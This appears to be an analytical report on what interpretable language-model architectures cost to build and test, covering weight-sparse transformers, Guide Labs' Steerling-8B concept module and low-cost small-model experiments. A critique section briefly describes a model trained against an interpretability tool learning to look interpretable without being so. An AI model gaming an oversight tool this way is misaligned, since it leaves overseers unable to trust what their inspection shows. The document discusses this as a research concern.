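Modern GPUs do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. The GPU copies a block from its main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip, multiplies it by another block, and writes back the result. This is fast because the numbers are next to each other in memory and the GPU can reuse each one many times. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Since those 33 can be anywhere in the block, the GPU has to either move and multiply the whole block or fetch them individually, which is inefficient.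 *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a review, also attributes the difficulty to GPUs' need for regular memory access.

The H100's general-purpose units can work on scattered numbers, but Gao and colleagues put their speed at only about 60 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. On arithmetic alone, the general-purpose units should be faster once fewer than 60/989, or about 6%, of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the team found that they were faster only below 1%, so handling scattered weights seems to slow them by about a factor of six. At a density of 1 in 1,000, they should be about 60 times faster than the Tensor Cores on arithmetic alone, or about ten times faster if the same slowdown applied.

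Nvidia's chips can also skip some zeros inside the Tensor Cores if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, even if nearly all weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the feature is difficult to use in training because the backward pass multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups of four no longer line up with the order in which the hardware reads them. Gao and colleagues saw some improvement from the feature, but generally less than a doubling.

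### What engineering could recover

Gao and colleagues' optimisation method can't yet use the faster sparse programs during training, and even if it could, they would speed up only part of the work. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter, 4 go to computing the output and passing the error back, which both multiply by the sparse weights. The other 2 go to calculating the weight updates, which multiplies two dense matrices. If the sparse calculations ran ten times faster, training would take as long as 2.4 FLOP per parameter do now, making it only 2.5 times faster. If they took no time at all, it would be three times faster. Running a finished model involves only computing the output, so it could get the full speedup.

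The update calculation is mostly wasted effort, because the method discards nearly all the updates. The trouble is that it needs the updates to choose which weights to keep. The researchers suggest approximating that choice or spreading it over many training steps. They list other problems that they think further research could solve:

- Many neurons stop activating during training and waste compute.
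- The training algorithm stores extra numbers for every weight, including the zeros, and early attempts to drop most of them made the models worse.
- Starting dense and becoming sparse gradually helps the model learn, but at large scale the dense phase would be very expensive.
- Finding the largest weights takes significant time, although a faster search has already reduced it.

The team left much of this undone because the changes would have made its code harder to modify and slowed its experiments. Drori reports training about three times faster than with the team's released code, which suggests that some of the slowness comes from ordinary inefficiency in that code.

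Gao and colleagues consider wiring a fundamental obstacle to efficient sparse hardware. A chip that handles scattered weights must carry each one separately to the circuit that uses it. The wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic, so even a purpose-built sparse chip would perform fewer operations per second for its size. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach dense ones in efficiency or to match the most capable models.

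The argument is convincing about operations per second, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty has to be, because a sparse model also needs fewer operations. Nobody has built hardware and training software that fully exploit this. The range of 100 to 1,000 is for a research prototype on hardware designed for dense models, and better engineering could reduce the penalty substantially but not eliminate it.

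Besides the hardware limit, the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues repeat this in the abstract of the version they presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, also describes the problem as unsolved. The two limits make each other worse. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and the current method has to store and multiply all of them.

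### Bridges to a dense model

Because large sparse models are expensive, Gao and colleagues also tried using small ones to explain dense models. They linked a sparse model to an existing dense one with bridges, the maps described earlier that translate between the two models' activations, and placed one before each attention block and one before each MLP.

The sparse model still learns to predict text, but the training loss has two additional terms. The first penalises translation errors. The second penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid, in which one model processes the text up to a bridge and the other runs the remaining blocks. This encourages the two models to do corresponding work at each layer as well as give the same answers. A four-layer model has eight blocks, each of which could come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.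 The team trained only on hybrids that switch models once.

In a second example of a bridge to the dense model, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The researchers found a channel in a sparse model that distinguishes lines needing a colon, changed it, and translated the change into the dense model. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the quotation-mark example. Both examples involve the same four-layer dense model and channels the researchers selected by hand, so they show only that the method can work.

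Bridges also don't solve the cost problem, because somebody still has to train the sparse companion. The researchers suggest that a frontier model's companion could cover only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusals.

Gao and colleagues plan to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 and study them as simpler counterparts of frontier models. They hope that a full account of even one such model would help explain how language models work in general. By the 6N rule, OpenAI used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3. A sparse model of the same capability would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, that is 22 million to 220 million GPU-hours, or $22 million to $440 million at the rental prices given earlier. The actual cost would probably be lower, because developers can now match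 GPT-3 with less compute than OpenAI used in 2020.

The plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways. The bracket trick worked on both kinds, which is some evidence that they do. The researchers also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting weights. This is weaker evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

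### Gao's view and cheaper kinds of sparsity

In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes "interpretable pretraining as a downside of our approach", which the team accepted because the circuits were so clean. He doesn't regard the study mainly as an argument for designing interpretable models. His goal is circuit sparsity, meaning that most features have no connection to most others. Setting weights to zero guarantees this if the model's own neurons and channels are the features. He calls the downside terrible and notes that other methods also aim for sparse connections.

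Activation sparsity takes less compute. It limits how many neurons are active at once but leaves their connections dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories, allowing only eight neurons per MLP to be active for each token. A language model given descriptions of individual neurons predicted where they would activate with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

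The sparse model's MLPs are eight times as wide as the dense model's. Each of its layers has about 5.7 times as many weights, so by the 2N rule the layers take about 5.7 times as much compute to run if the processor calculates every neuron. This is far below 100 times, but the models have only five layers and deal with a very simple subject. Their neurons also keep all their connections, so the method doesn't guarantee the sparse wiring that Gao wants.

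Researchers can also add sparsity to an existing model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention and suggests combining it with sparse weights. Yan and colleagues rewrote the main weight matrices of GPT-2 small as products of sparse matrices and compared the result with a sparse model they had trained from scratch. With about 27 million nonzero weights each, the two models had almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45), but the rewriting used 20.6 million tokens and the training from scratch used 2.9 billion. Circuit sizes were similar on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits hurt the rewritten model's performance but barely affected that of the model trained from scratch.

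Only about 68% of the weights in that comparison were zero, versus 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the same approach may not work at the higher sparsity. The token counts also leave out GPT-2's original training, which OpenAI had paid for in 2019.

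## Steerling-8B: what one full-scale interpretable training run cost and showed

Weight-sparse transformers are so inefficient that researchers have studied only small ones. Guide Labs, by contrast, reports that its concept module makes a model only slightly less efficient, but it had to pretrain Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to support that claim. It released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report in June. Guide Labs made all the measurements itself and has a commercial interest in the results, because it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity.

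### How the concept module divides a prediction

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, not strictly from left to right, using the earlier text as context. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it trains the model on blanks, which lets them estimate how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with a blank. A standard model isn't trained on blanks, so its output when given one may be uninformative.

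After the last of the transformer's 32 layers, each position holds a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which an ordinary model would pass straight to the output layer. The concept module sits in between and splits h into three parts:

h = h_known + h_unknown + h_residual.

- h_known comes from 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs defined before training.
- h_unknown comes from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model develops for itself.
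- h_residual is whatever the concepts don't account for.

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. The output layer is linear, so every token's score is a sum of contributions. This sum works as in the earlier "verdict" example, with added terms for unknown concepts and the residual. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, which keeps the list of contributions short enough to read.

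The residual equals h minus the other two parts, so the three parts always sum to exactly h. Outside training, the output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module. This helps explain why the module reduces capability only slightly, but it also means the architecture alone doesn't force predictions to go through named concepts.

Training pushes the model to use concepts. The team added three terms to the usual prediction loss. One trains the known concepts to match the labels on the text, another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and the third penalises overlap between the two groups. The team also set parts of the residual to zero at random so that the model couldn't depend on the residual.

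The labels apply to passages, not to single tokens. If the model gives each token t a probability p_t of expressing a concept, the probability for the passage is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. One token with a high probability is enough to satisfy the label, so the model has to learn on its own where in the passage the concept appears.

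### Labelling the training text

No suitable list of concepts existed for such a large corpus, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. The team sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, gave each passage about 10 to 15 descriptive tags. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning and discarded incoherent groups. Mistral Small named the remaining groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. The team then trained a labeller based on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran it on 11 billion passages, which contained 1.5 trillion tokens.

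The design approach therefore benefits from open-weight models too. Guide Labs would have spent much more if it had first needed to train a model that could write the tags.

The automatic labels are usable but noisy. Mistral Small also rated how well labels fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the small labeller's predictions on new passages averaged 2.94. Human ratings of smaller samples of tags and concepts followed the same pattern and were about 0.4 points higher.

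Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concepts made sense to people by showing annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. In a second, blind test on 34 concepts, annotators rated Atlas's names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators at 3.50. This is good evidence that Atlas's names describe the typical words well.

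### The bill

Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours. Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens in mid-training, a shorter stage meant to strengthen weak areas. Madsen and colleagues estimate that both stages together used 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 6.5 × 10²² because their formula includes the concept module, which accounts for only about 3% of the total, and attention over long texts.

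The table's pretraining GPU-hours are Guide Labs' own figure. The other entries are estimates from the paper's compute formula and the 2N rule, converted to GPU-hours at the pretraining run's speed, about 37% of the A100's peak.

| | Compute (FLOP) | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.8 × 10²² | 161,000 |
| Mid-training | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 20,000 |
| Eight test runs for mid-training, 10 billion tokens each | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 11,000 |
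| IsoFLOP sweeps of four model families | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 14,000 |
| Ablations on a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 2–3 × 10²¹ | 5,000–7,000 |
| Running the labeller on the corpus | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| Total | about 9.1 × 10²² | about 216,000 |

The four families are a standard next-token model and a diffusion model, each with and without the concept module. The estimate for the sweeps assumes five separate runs at each budget, but the true figure is probably lower because the team took several checkpoints from the same run and finished each separately.

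At the rental price given earlier, $1 to $2 an hour, pretraining would cost about $161,000 to $322,000, and all the work in the table would cost $216,000 to $432,000. These are rough estimates because that price is for small experiments, not for 320 linked processors running for three weeks. The table also excludes the tagging by Mistral Small, instruction tuning, storage and any abandoned experiments.

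Salaries probably cost more than the computing. The report has nine authors, and paying them even $50,000 each for a year would exceed the highest estimate in the table. A start-up can afford such a project, but few university groups could commit so many people and processors to one architecture.

### Why small versions give the wrong picture

The concept library stays the same size however small the transformer is, so in the smallest models the module is much larger than the transformer it is meant to explain.

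| Transformer parameters | Module parameters | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 74 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 104 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 313 million | 5% |
| About 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | about 330 million | 4% |

By the paper's formula, the module also takes about two-thirds of the compute in the smallest model. A researcher who compared that model with a standard one at equal compute would conclude that concepts add a very large overhead, although most of that overhead would disappear in a larger model.

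The trend across sizes misleads in the opposite direction. As the models grow, the module takes up a smaller share of the compute, so their loss falls faster than it would from extra compute alone. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and started the concept sweeps at a higher budget to reduce it, but it still affected the results. A straight line through the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the measured loss was 2.72. On that line, a model would reach 2.72 with about a fourteenth of the compute Guide Labs used.

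A curve that levels off towards a minimum loss gave a much better prediction, 2.61. Some of the remaining error may come from differences in training. The small models were trained only on web text, with the share of hidden tokens drawn evenly between 5% and 95%. Steerling-8B's training data also included code, mathematics and synthetic text, and for most of its training the share of hidden tokens followed a different schedule.

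### Problems that appeared only at full scale

The schedule Guide Labs chose for how many tokens to hide at each stage of diffusion training caused one of the problems that the small tests had missed. The team had compared an even spread with a schedule that hid about 20% of the tokens at first and about 80% at the end. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rising schedule gave a very slightly lower loss, so the team chose it.

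In the full run, Steerling-8B's scores on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, peaked around the midpoint and then fell. The decline began around the time the masking schedule passed 50%. The MMLU score lost about a quarter of its peak value and ended at 29.8%, not far above chance. To test whether heavy masking was the cause, the team continued training the finished model for 10 billion tokens in two ways. The MMLU score fell to 28.0% with about 80% of the tokens hidden but rose to 41.6% with an even spread of masking rates. This is strong evidence that heavy masking caused the decline. The smaller model probably had too little knowledge for the same damage to show.

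The second problem was that known and unknown concepts did not stay separate. Overlap between the two groups was low for about two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply. Early in training, the module's guesses are poor, so the team often replaced them with values based on the correct labels, then gradually did this less so that the model would learn to use its own guesses. Madsen and colleagues blame the rise in overlap on heavy masking combined with less help from the labels. That combination never produced a visible effect in the ablations, and their evidence is mainly that the changes happened at the same time.

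In mid-training, the team also penalised overlap between the residual and the known concepts. The overlap score fell from 1.91 to 1.55, but rose to 2.86 after the next stage, instruction tuning, which turned the model into an assistant.

The third problem was that the model responded poorly to steering. To steer it, a user adds a concept's direction to the activations while the model generates text. The team tried this with 72 concepts on a late pretraining checkpoint. Mistral Small then scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them.

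| | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Pretraining had not included this kind of intervention, so Steerling-8B had not learned how to respond to it. The team added four short phases of steering training to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens, each labeled with a concept. Steering improved, but its combined score still only matched that of prompting the pretrained model with a description of the concept. Knowing how much a concept contributes to one token's score evidently doesn't guarantee good control over a whole passage.

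Guide Labs was fortunate that it could repair most of the damage in mid-training, which took about an eighth of the compute that repeating pretraining would have. Mid-training also addressed a more ordinary mistake, the shortage of mathematics and code in the original corpus.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. It averaged 51.6, while the six averaged 57.8. The claim that it comes within about 10% of models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute is based on this comparison. The compute multiples in the table come from their summary of the report. The third column leaves out the two mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives the average on a different set of six benchmarks after instruction tuning.

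| | Compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | All seven | Without mathematics | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 | |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |

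Steerling-8B has a higher overall average than Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B only because of its mathematics scores, and without those it comes last. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, so its lead over these two older models probably comes more from the added mathematics text than from the architecture.

LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it is also a masked diffusion model. With about twice the compute, it scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B before instruction tuning and 21 points higher afterwards. The two models differed in training data and instruction tuning, so the gap doesn't measure the concept module's effect on performance. But a developer choosing between them would still find Steerling-8B weaker, especially after instruction tuning, the stage that matters most for an assistant.

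All six models compared with Steerling-8B came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer models of this size are considerably stronger. Steerling-8B is capable for its training budget, but the comparison doesn't show that it could compete with current products.

### Whether the penalty stays fixed

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B only with other developers' models. Training a matched standard model, a diffusion model of the same size without the concept module, would have taken about 175,000 A100-hours, or $175,000 to $350,000 at the same prices. That would have almost doubled the cost of the project.

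The evidence for a small, constant penalty therefore comes from much smaller models. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared models with and without the module at three sizes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same in each pair, and the paper called interpretability a "fixed tax". But both models in a pair had transformers of the same size, so the one with the module had more parameters in total and used more compute per token.

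The later sweeps make a fairer comparison because their compute totals include the module. Their budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The budget ranges for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest sweep budget and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. With that largest budget, a transformer with 5.7 billion parameters could train on fewer than 8 billion tokens.

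The fitted exponents are higher for models with the concept module than for those without it. For next-token models, the exponent is 0.070 with the module and 0.060 without. For diffusion models, it is 0.072 with and 0.053 without. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair. This conflicts with the summary on the company's website, where Madsen and colleagues say that models with and without concepts improve at the same rate, with a constant gap between them.

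The gap may shrink because small concept models have an oversized module, which matters less as the models grow. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of these numbers, which is that concept models eventually overtake standard ones. The shrinking overhead could also hide a real penalty throughout the range that Guide Labs tested, if the loss from training with concepts grew slowly with scale.

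The estimates of the lowest possible loss are too uncertain to settle the question. For diffusion models with concepts, the best estimate is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47. Without concepts, it is 2.66, with an interval from 1.95 to 2.84. There is no obvious reason why a module that leaves h unchanged should lower the limit so much, so the difference probably reflects the bias in the small models. The limit also depends on how the diffusion models' loss is estimated, and four methods applied to the same models without concepts gave limits from 1.9 to 3.4.

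These comparisons also leave out any extra compute diffusion may need. Madsen and colleagues measured the module's effect on Steerling-8B's type of model against a diffusion baseline, but they adopted diffusion partly to make explanations more reliable. If diffusion needs more compute than next-token training to reach the same capability, that extra compute should count toward the total for the interpretable design. We can't tell from the losses whether it does, because a diffusion model's loss is an upper bound and isn't directly comparable with a next-token model's.

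Still, the module itself most plausibly imposes only a small penalty, because it adds little compute at eight billion parameters and doesn't restrict what the output layer receives. The evidence that the penalty stays small in much larger models is weak.

### What the module leaves unexplained

Madsen and colleagues enforced the restriction fully by removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that it had to predict from the concepts alone. Its loss was higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

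This result is hard to reconcile with the design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025, which had no residual and apparently lost almost no accuracy. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the released weights, also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a model trained with a residual may still do well without it on multiple-choice tests, which are a poor measure of the quality of longer text. The ablation is better evidence of how much a strict bottleneck hurts performance, because it compares models trained with and without the residual from the start.

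The company's main measure of how much the model uses its concepts can overstate their role. For each prediction, Madsen and colleagues add up the contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, ignoring their signs, and calculate the share that comes from concepts. That share was 87.6% after mid-training. Suppose that known concepts contribute +10, unknown concepts −8 and the residual +1. The final score is 3, a third of which comes from the residual, but the measure gives concepts a share of 18/19, or about 95%.

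The measure also counts known and unknown concepts together. Unknown concepts have no labels during training, so someone has to examine and name them afterwards, much as researchers do with sparse autoencoder features. A model could score highly even if most of its predictions came from concepts nobody had defined in advance.

Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5 for how well its concepts' names fit the tokens those concepts make more likely. Mistral Small judged the fit and had also written most of the names, so the score may be somewhat too high. The human tests of the names offer some reassurance, but they tested the names against typical words in the training text, not against the tokens that Steerling-8B's concepts promote.

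Forecasts of these scores were less reliable than the headline suggests. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the overlap between known and unknown concepts was 1.55, lower than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone. A second forecast, which treated model size and training text separately, had fitted the small models better. It predicted 0.62, and the actual overlap was 2.5 times that.

After the weights were released, an outside critic raised a more basic objection in a forum post also called *Steerling-8B*. The critic compares the module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer and worries about training its activations to match labels. Some researchers call training against an interpretability tool "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to score well on the tool without becoming easier to understand. On this view, Steerling-8B could appear interpretable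 even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

The later report partly answers this objection, because each concept's contribution is a term in the token's score, and removing it at the output layer changes the score by exactly that amount. But a concept's name can still leave out some of what the concept encodes. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender. Training on labels discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

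The objection is stronger for the rest of the model. The 32 transformer layers do most of the computation before the module receives h. If the model completes a sentence with "Paris", the module might show a large contribution from a concept such as French geography, but it wouldn't show how the earlier layers retrieved the city's name. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head, and in their summary they describe the model as "not a fully transparent model". To trace the earlier steps, a researcher would still have to patch activations or train a sparse autoencoder, as with any other open-weight model.

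## Cheaper ways to test interpretable architectures

According to step 2 of the argument about costs, a team needs expensive pretraining to show that an interpretable architecture is competitive. At rental prices, the computing behind Steerling-8B would cost $216,000 to $432,000. But research on such architectures can begin without an expensive training run. A group can train a small model, build on a published training recipe, convert an open-weight model or study an interpretable model that somebody else has released.

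### Small models trained from scratch

Two public contests show how the price of training a small language model has fallen. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to reach a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text using eight H100s, starting from the design of GPT-2 small. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a run of 77.5 seconds by the company's automated research system, against a previous best of 79.7 seconds. Recursive measured this result itself, but a difference of about two seconds has little effect on a researcher's budget. A 77.5-second run on eight H100s uses 0.17 GPU-hours, which costs about 50 cents at $3 per GPU-hour.

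The second contest, from Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* project, has a more demanding target, which is to match the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, on a combined score from 22 benchmarks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training that model in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy needed three hours on eight H100s, or about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). By March the time was down to two hours and the price to $48. The software vendor Apidog, a weaker source, gives a later record of 1.65 hours. The 2026 prices are based on $3 per GPU-hour, more than the $1 to $2 in the earlier estimates.

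Even $48 can be too much. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) builds an exercise around nanochat but notes that student projects don't usually have this much compute, so its readers train a model with only four layers.

A researcher can test a change to the architecture without paying for the full run. Karpathy edits the code, trains a 12-layer model in about five minutes for about $2, and checks whether the change helped. He only has to choose the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rate and length of training from that. Changes to the project have to work at every depth, which excludes tricks that help at only one size.

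*LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, gives costs for a wider range of sizes. The team used Nvidia GH200s, whose GPUs are from the same generation as the H100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | $0.60 |
| 60 million | 2 billion | 0.7 | $2.10 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | $5.10 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | $700 |
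| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | $5,100 |

A project with 100 runs at 100 million parameters would take 170 GPU-hours. *LinMix* estimates that preliminary work and failed jobs added 50% to the compute for its reported experiments, so 255 hours is a safer figure. The earlier budget for a newcomer to reverse-engineering was 200 hours on a rented processor. Starting either kind of work therefore costs about the same, if the newcomer to interpretable design accepts a tiny model.

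At this size a team can find out whether an architecture trains and whether its parts are readable. It can also afford to train a matched standard model, which Guide Labs did not do for Steerling-8B, and to repeat each run several times. It needs the repeats because short runs are noisy. When METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve the speedrun code, two of the older models appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final programs.

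But small models know very little. The *nanochat* documentation compares talking to its GPT-2-level model to talking to a kindergartener. A researcher who wants to know whether an architecture would expose deception or a long chain of reasoning won't find much of either in such a model. Small tests have also misled Anthropic and Guide Labs about how their designs would behave at full size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable, and attributes much of this to small models being unusually hard to tune. If that is right, the remedy is more tuning runs, which cost a few dollars each at this size.

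Some small tests overstate how much extra compute a new architecture needs at larger scale. In *LinMix*, a model with a newer kind of attention took 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as a standard one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.17 times as many at a billion. *LinMix* attributes the difference to a constant overhead in the new layers. Steerling-8B's concept module also inflates the extra compute measured in small tests, because it is much larger than a small transformer.

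### What a published recipe saves

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-recipe models, whose developers also release the training code, the settings, intermediate snapshots and enough information to rebuild the training data. Researchers can patch activations with only the weights, but they need the recipe to change the architecture, because otherwise they have to assemble a corpus and tune a standard model before they can begin.

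The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and Marin's models are open in this sense. Marin began at Stanford in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now does most of the development. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Marin publishes its discussions and failed experiments as well as its code and data sources. Other teams can use the record of failed experiments to skip some of their own ablations.

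*Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) reused the training corpus of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in the same order, along with OLMo's evaluation code. It trained models with 113 million parameters on the first 2.5 billion tokens and models with 403 million on the first 7 billion. Training two architectures on the same text in the same order rules out data order as the cause of any difference in loss. The largest run, at eight billion parameters, took about eight days on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. The study wasn't about interpretability, but a team with an interpretable design could use the same method.

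Training a model can be expensive even when the recipe is freely available. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute, would cost $200,000, and that repeating the training of SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, would cost $719,000. To lower the cost, they developed their own recipe and trained a standard transformer with two billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens for $6,900, using consumer graphics cards (Nvidia's RTX 5090) at about 31 cents an hour. On their tests, it came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model from a shorter training run, which cost $4,400, beat the older Qwen2-1.5B.

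The $6,900 covers 22,514 GPU-hours of training, but not salaries or the small experiments the team ran to choose its data. An investment firm provided computing for free, and the last part of the run used 96 GPUs. With 24 GPUs throughout, the run would have taken about 39 days.

This is the most useful of the low-cost results for the design approach. A team could put an interpretable architecture into the Puro recipe, train it on the same data and use the published model as the baseline. The test would cost about $6,900 with an efficiency penalty of 1 and about $16,000 with a penalty of 2.3. Luo and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates training cost to average benchmark scores. A team with only $3,000 could use it to estimate the average score a standard model would have reached for the same money.

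The recipe may not suit every design. It is efficient partly because it does most of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, and partly because its optimiser holds the overall magnitude of each main weight matrix constant during training. A weight-sparse model might need different methods, which would reduce the saving.

### Three academic designs

Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, show how much a university group could do even before these price falls. A Backpack stores several vectors for each word in its vocabulary, each capturing a different aspect of the word. A transformer computes a weight for each vector from the text, and the model scores the next word from the weighted sum. Because context can change only the weights, each vector always raises the scores of the same next words, although the transformer that computes the weights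 is as opaque as any other. The researchers found a vector that carried gender for occupations such as "nurse", and reducing its weight made the model's choice of pronouns less stereotyped. Their Backpack had 170 million parameters and matched the loss of a standard transformer with 124 million.

Monet, by Jungwoo Park and colleagues, is a mixture-of-experts model with so many experts that each can specialise in something narrow. Each layer has 262,144 (512 × 512) experts, which would take far too much memory to store separately. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half to form an expert. The number of stored parameters therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. When the researchers switched off the experts associated with one academic subject, the model lost accuracy mainly in that subject.

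Monet trained models at three sizes, up to 4.1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and their benchmark averages were close to those of standard models of similar size. By the 6N rule, the largest run takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, that is about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $5,200 at $3 an hour. A matched standard model costs about the same, so a university could afford a fair comparison. But the largest model was trained on only 24 tokens per parameter, against nearly 1,900 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its training compute was also barely above the level at which Marin saw benchmark accuracy begin to rise from chance, so two models can score alike because neither has learned much of what the benchmarks test.

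The bilinear MLP, which Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues studied in 2024, is a smaller change to the transformer. An ordinary MLP passes each neuron's input through a curved function, and this makes it hard to tell from the weights alone how two inputs interact. A bilinear MLP computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Suppose that the sums are x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁. Their product is

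(x₁ + 2x₂) × 3x₁ = 3x₁² + 6x₁x₂.

The coefficient 6 is the exact strength of the interaction between the two inputs, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text. With thousands of inputs there are millions of such coefficients, so the researchers used standard linear algebra to find the few combinations of inputs that matter most to a given output. They analysed image classifiers and small language models. The method covers one layer at a time. In a deep model, each layer's products become inputs to the next, and attention adds its own nonlinearity, so the whole computation is much harder to write down.

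All three designs keep much of the standard transformer, so a small group can reuse existing code and settings, but large parts of each model still need reverse-engineering. The evidence on capability covers only models of up to a few billion parameters.

### Converting an open-weight model

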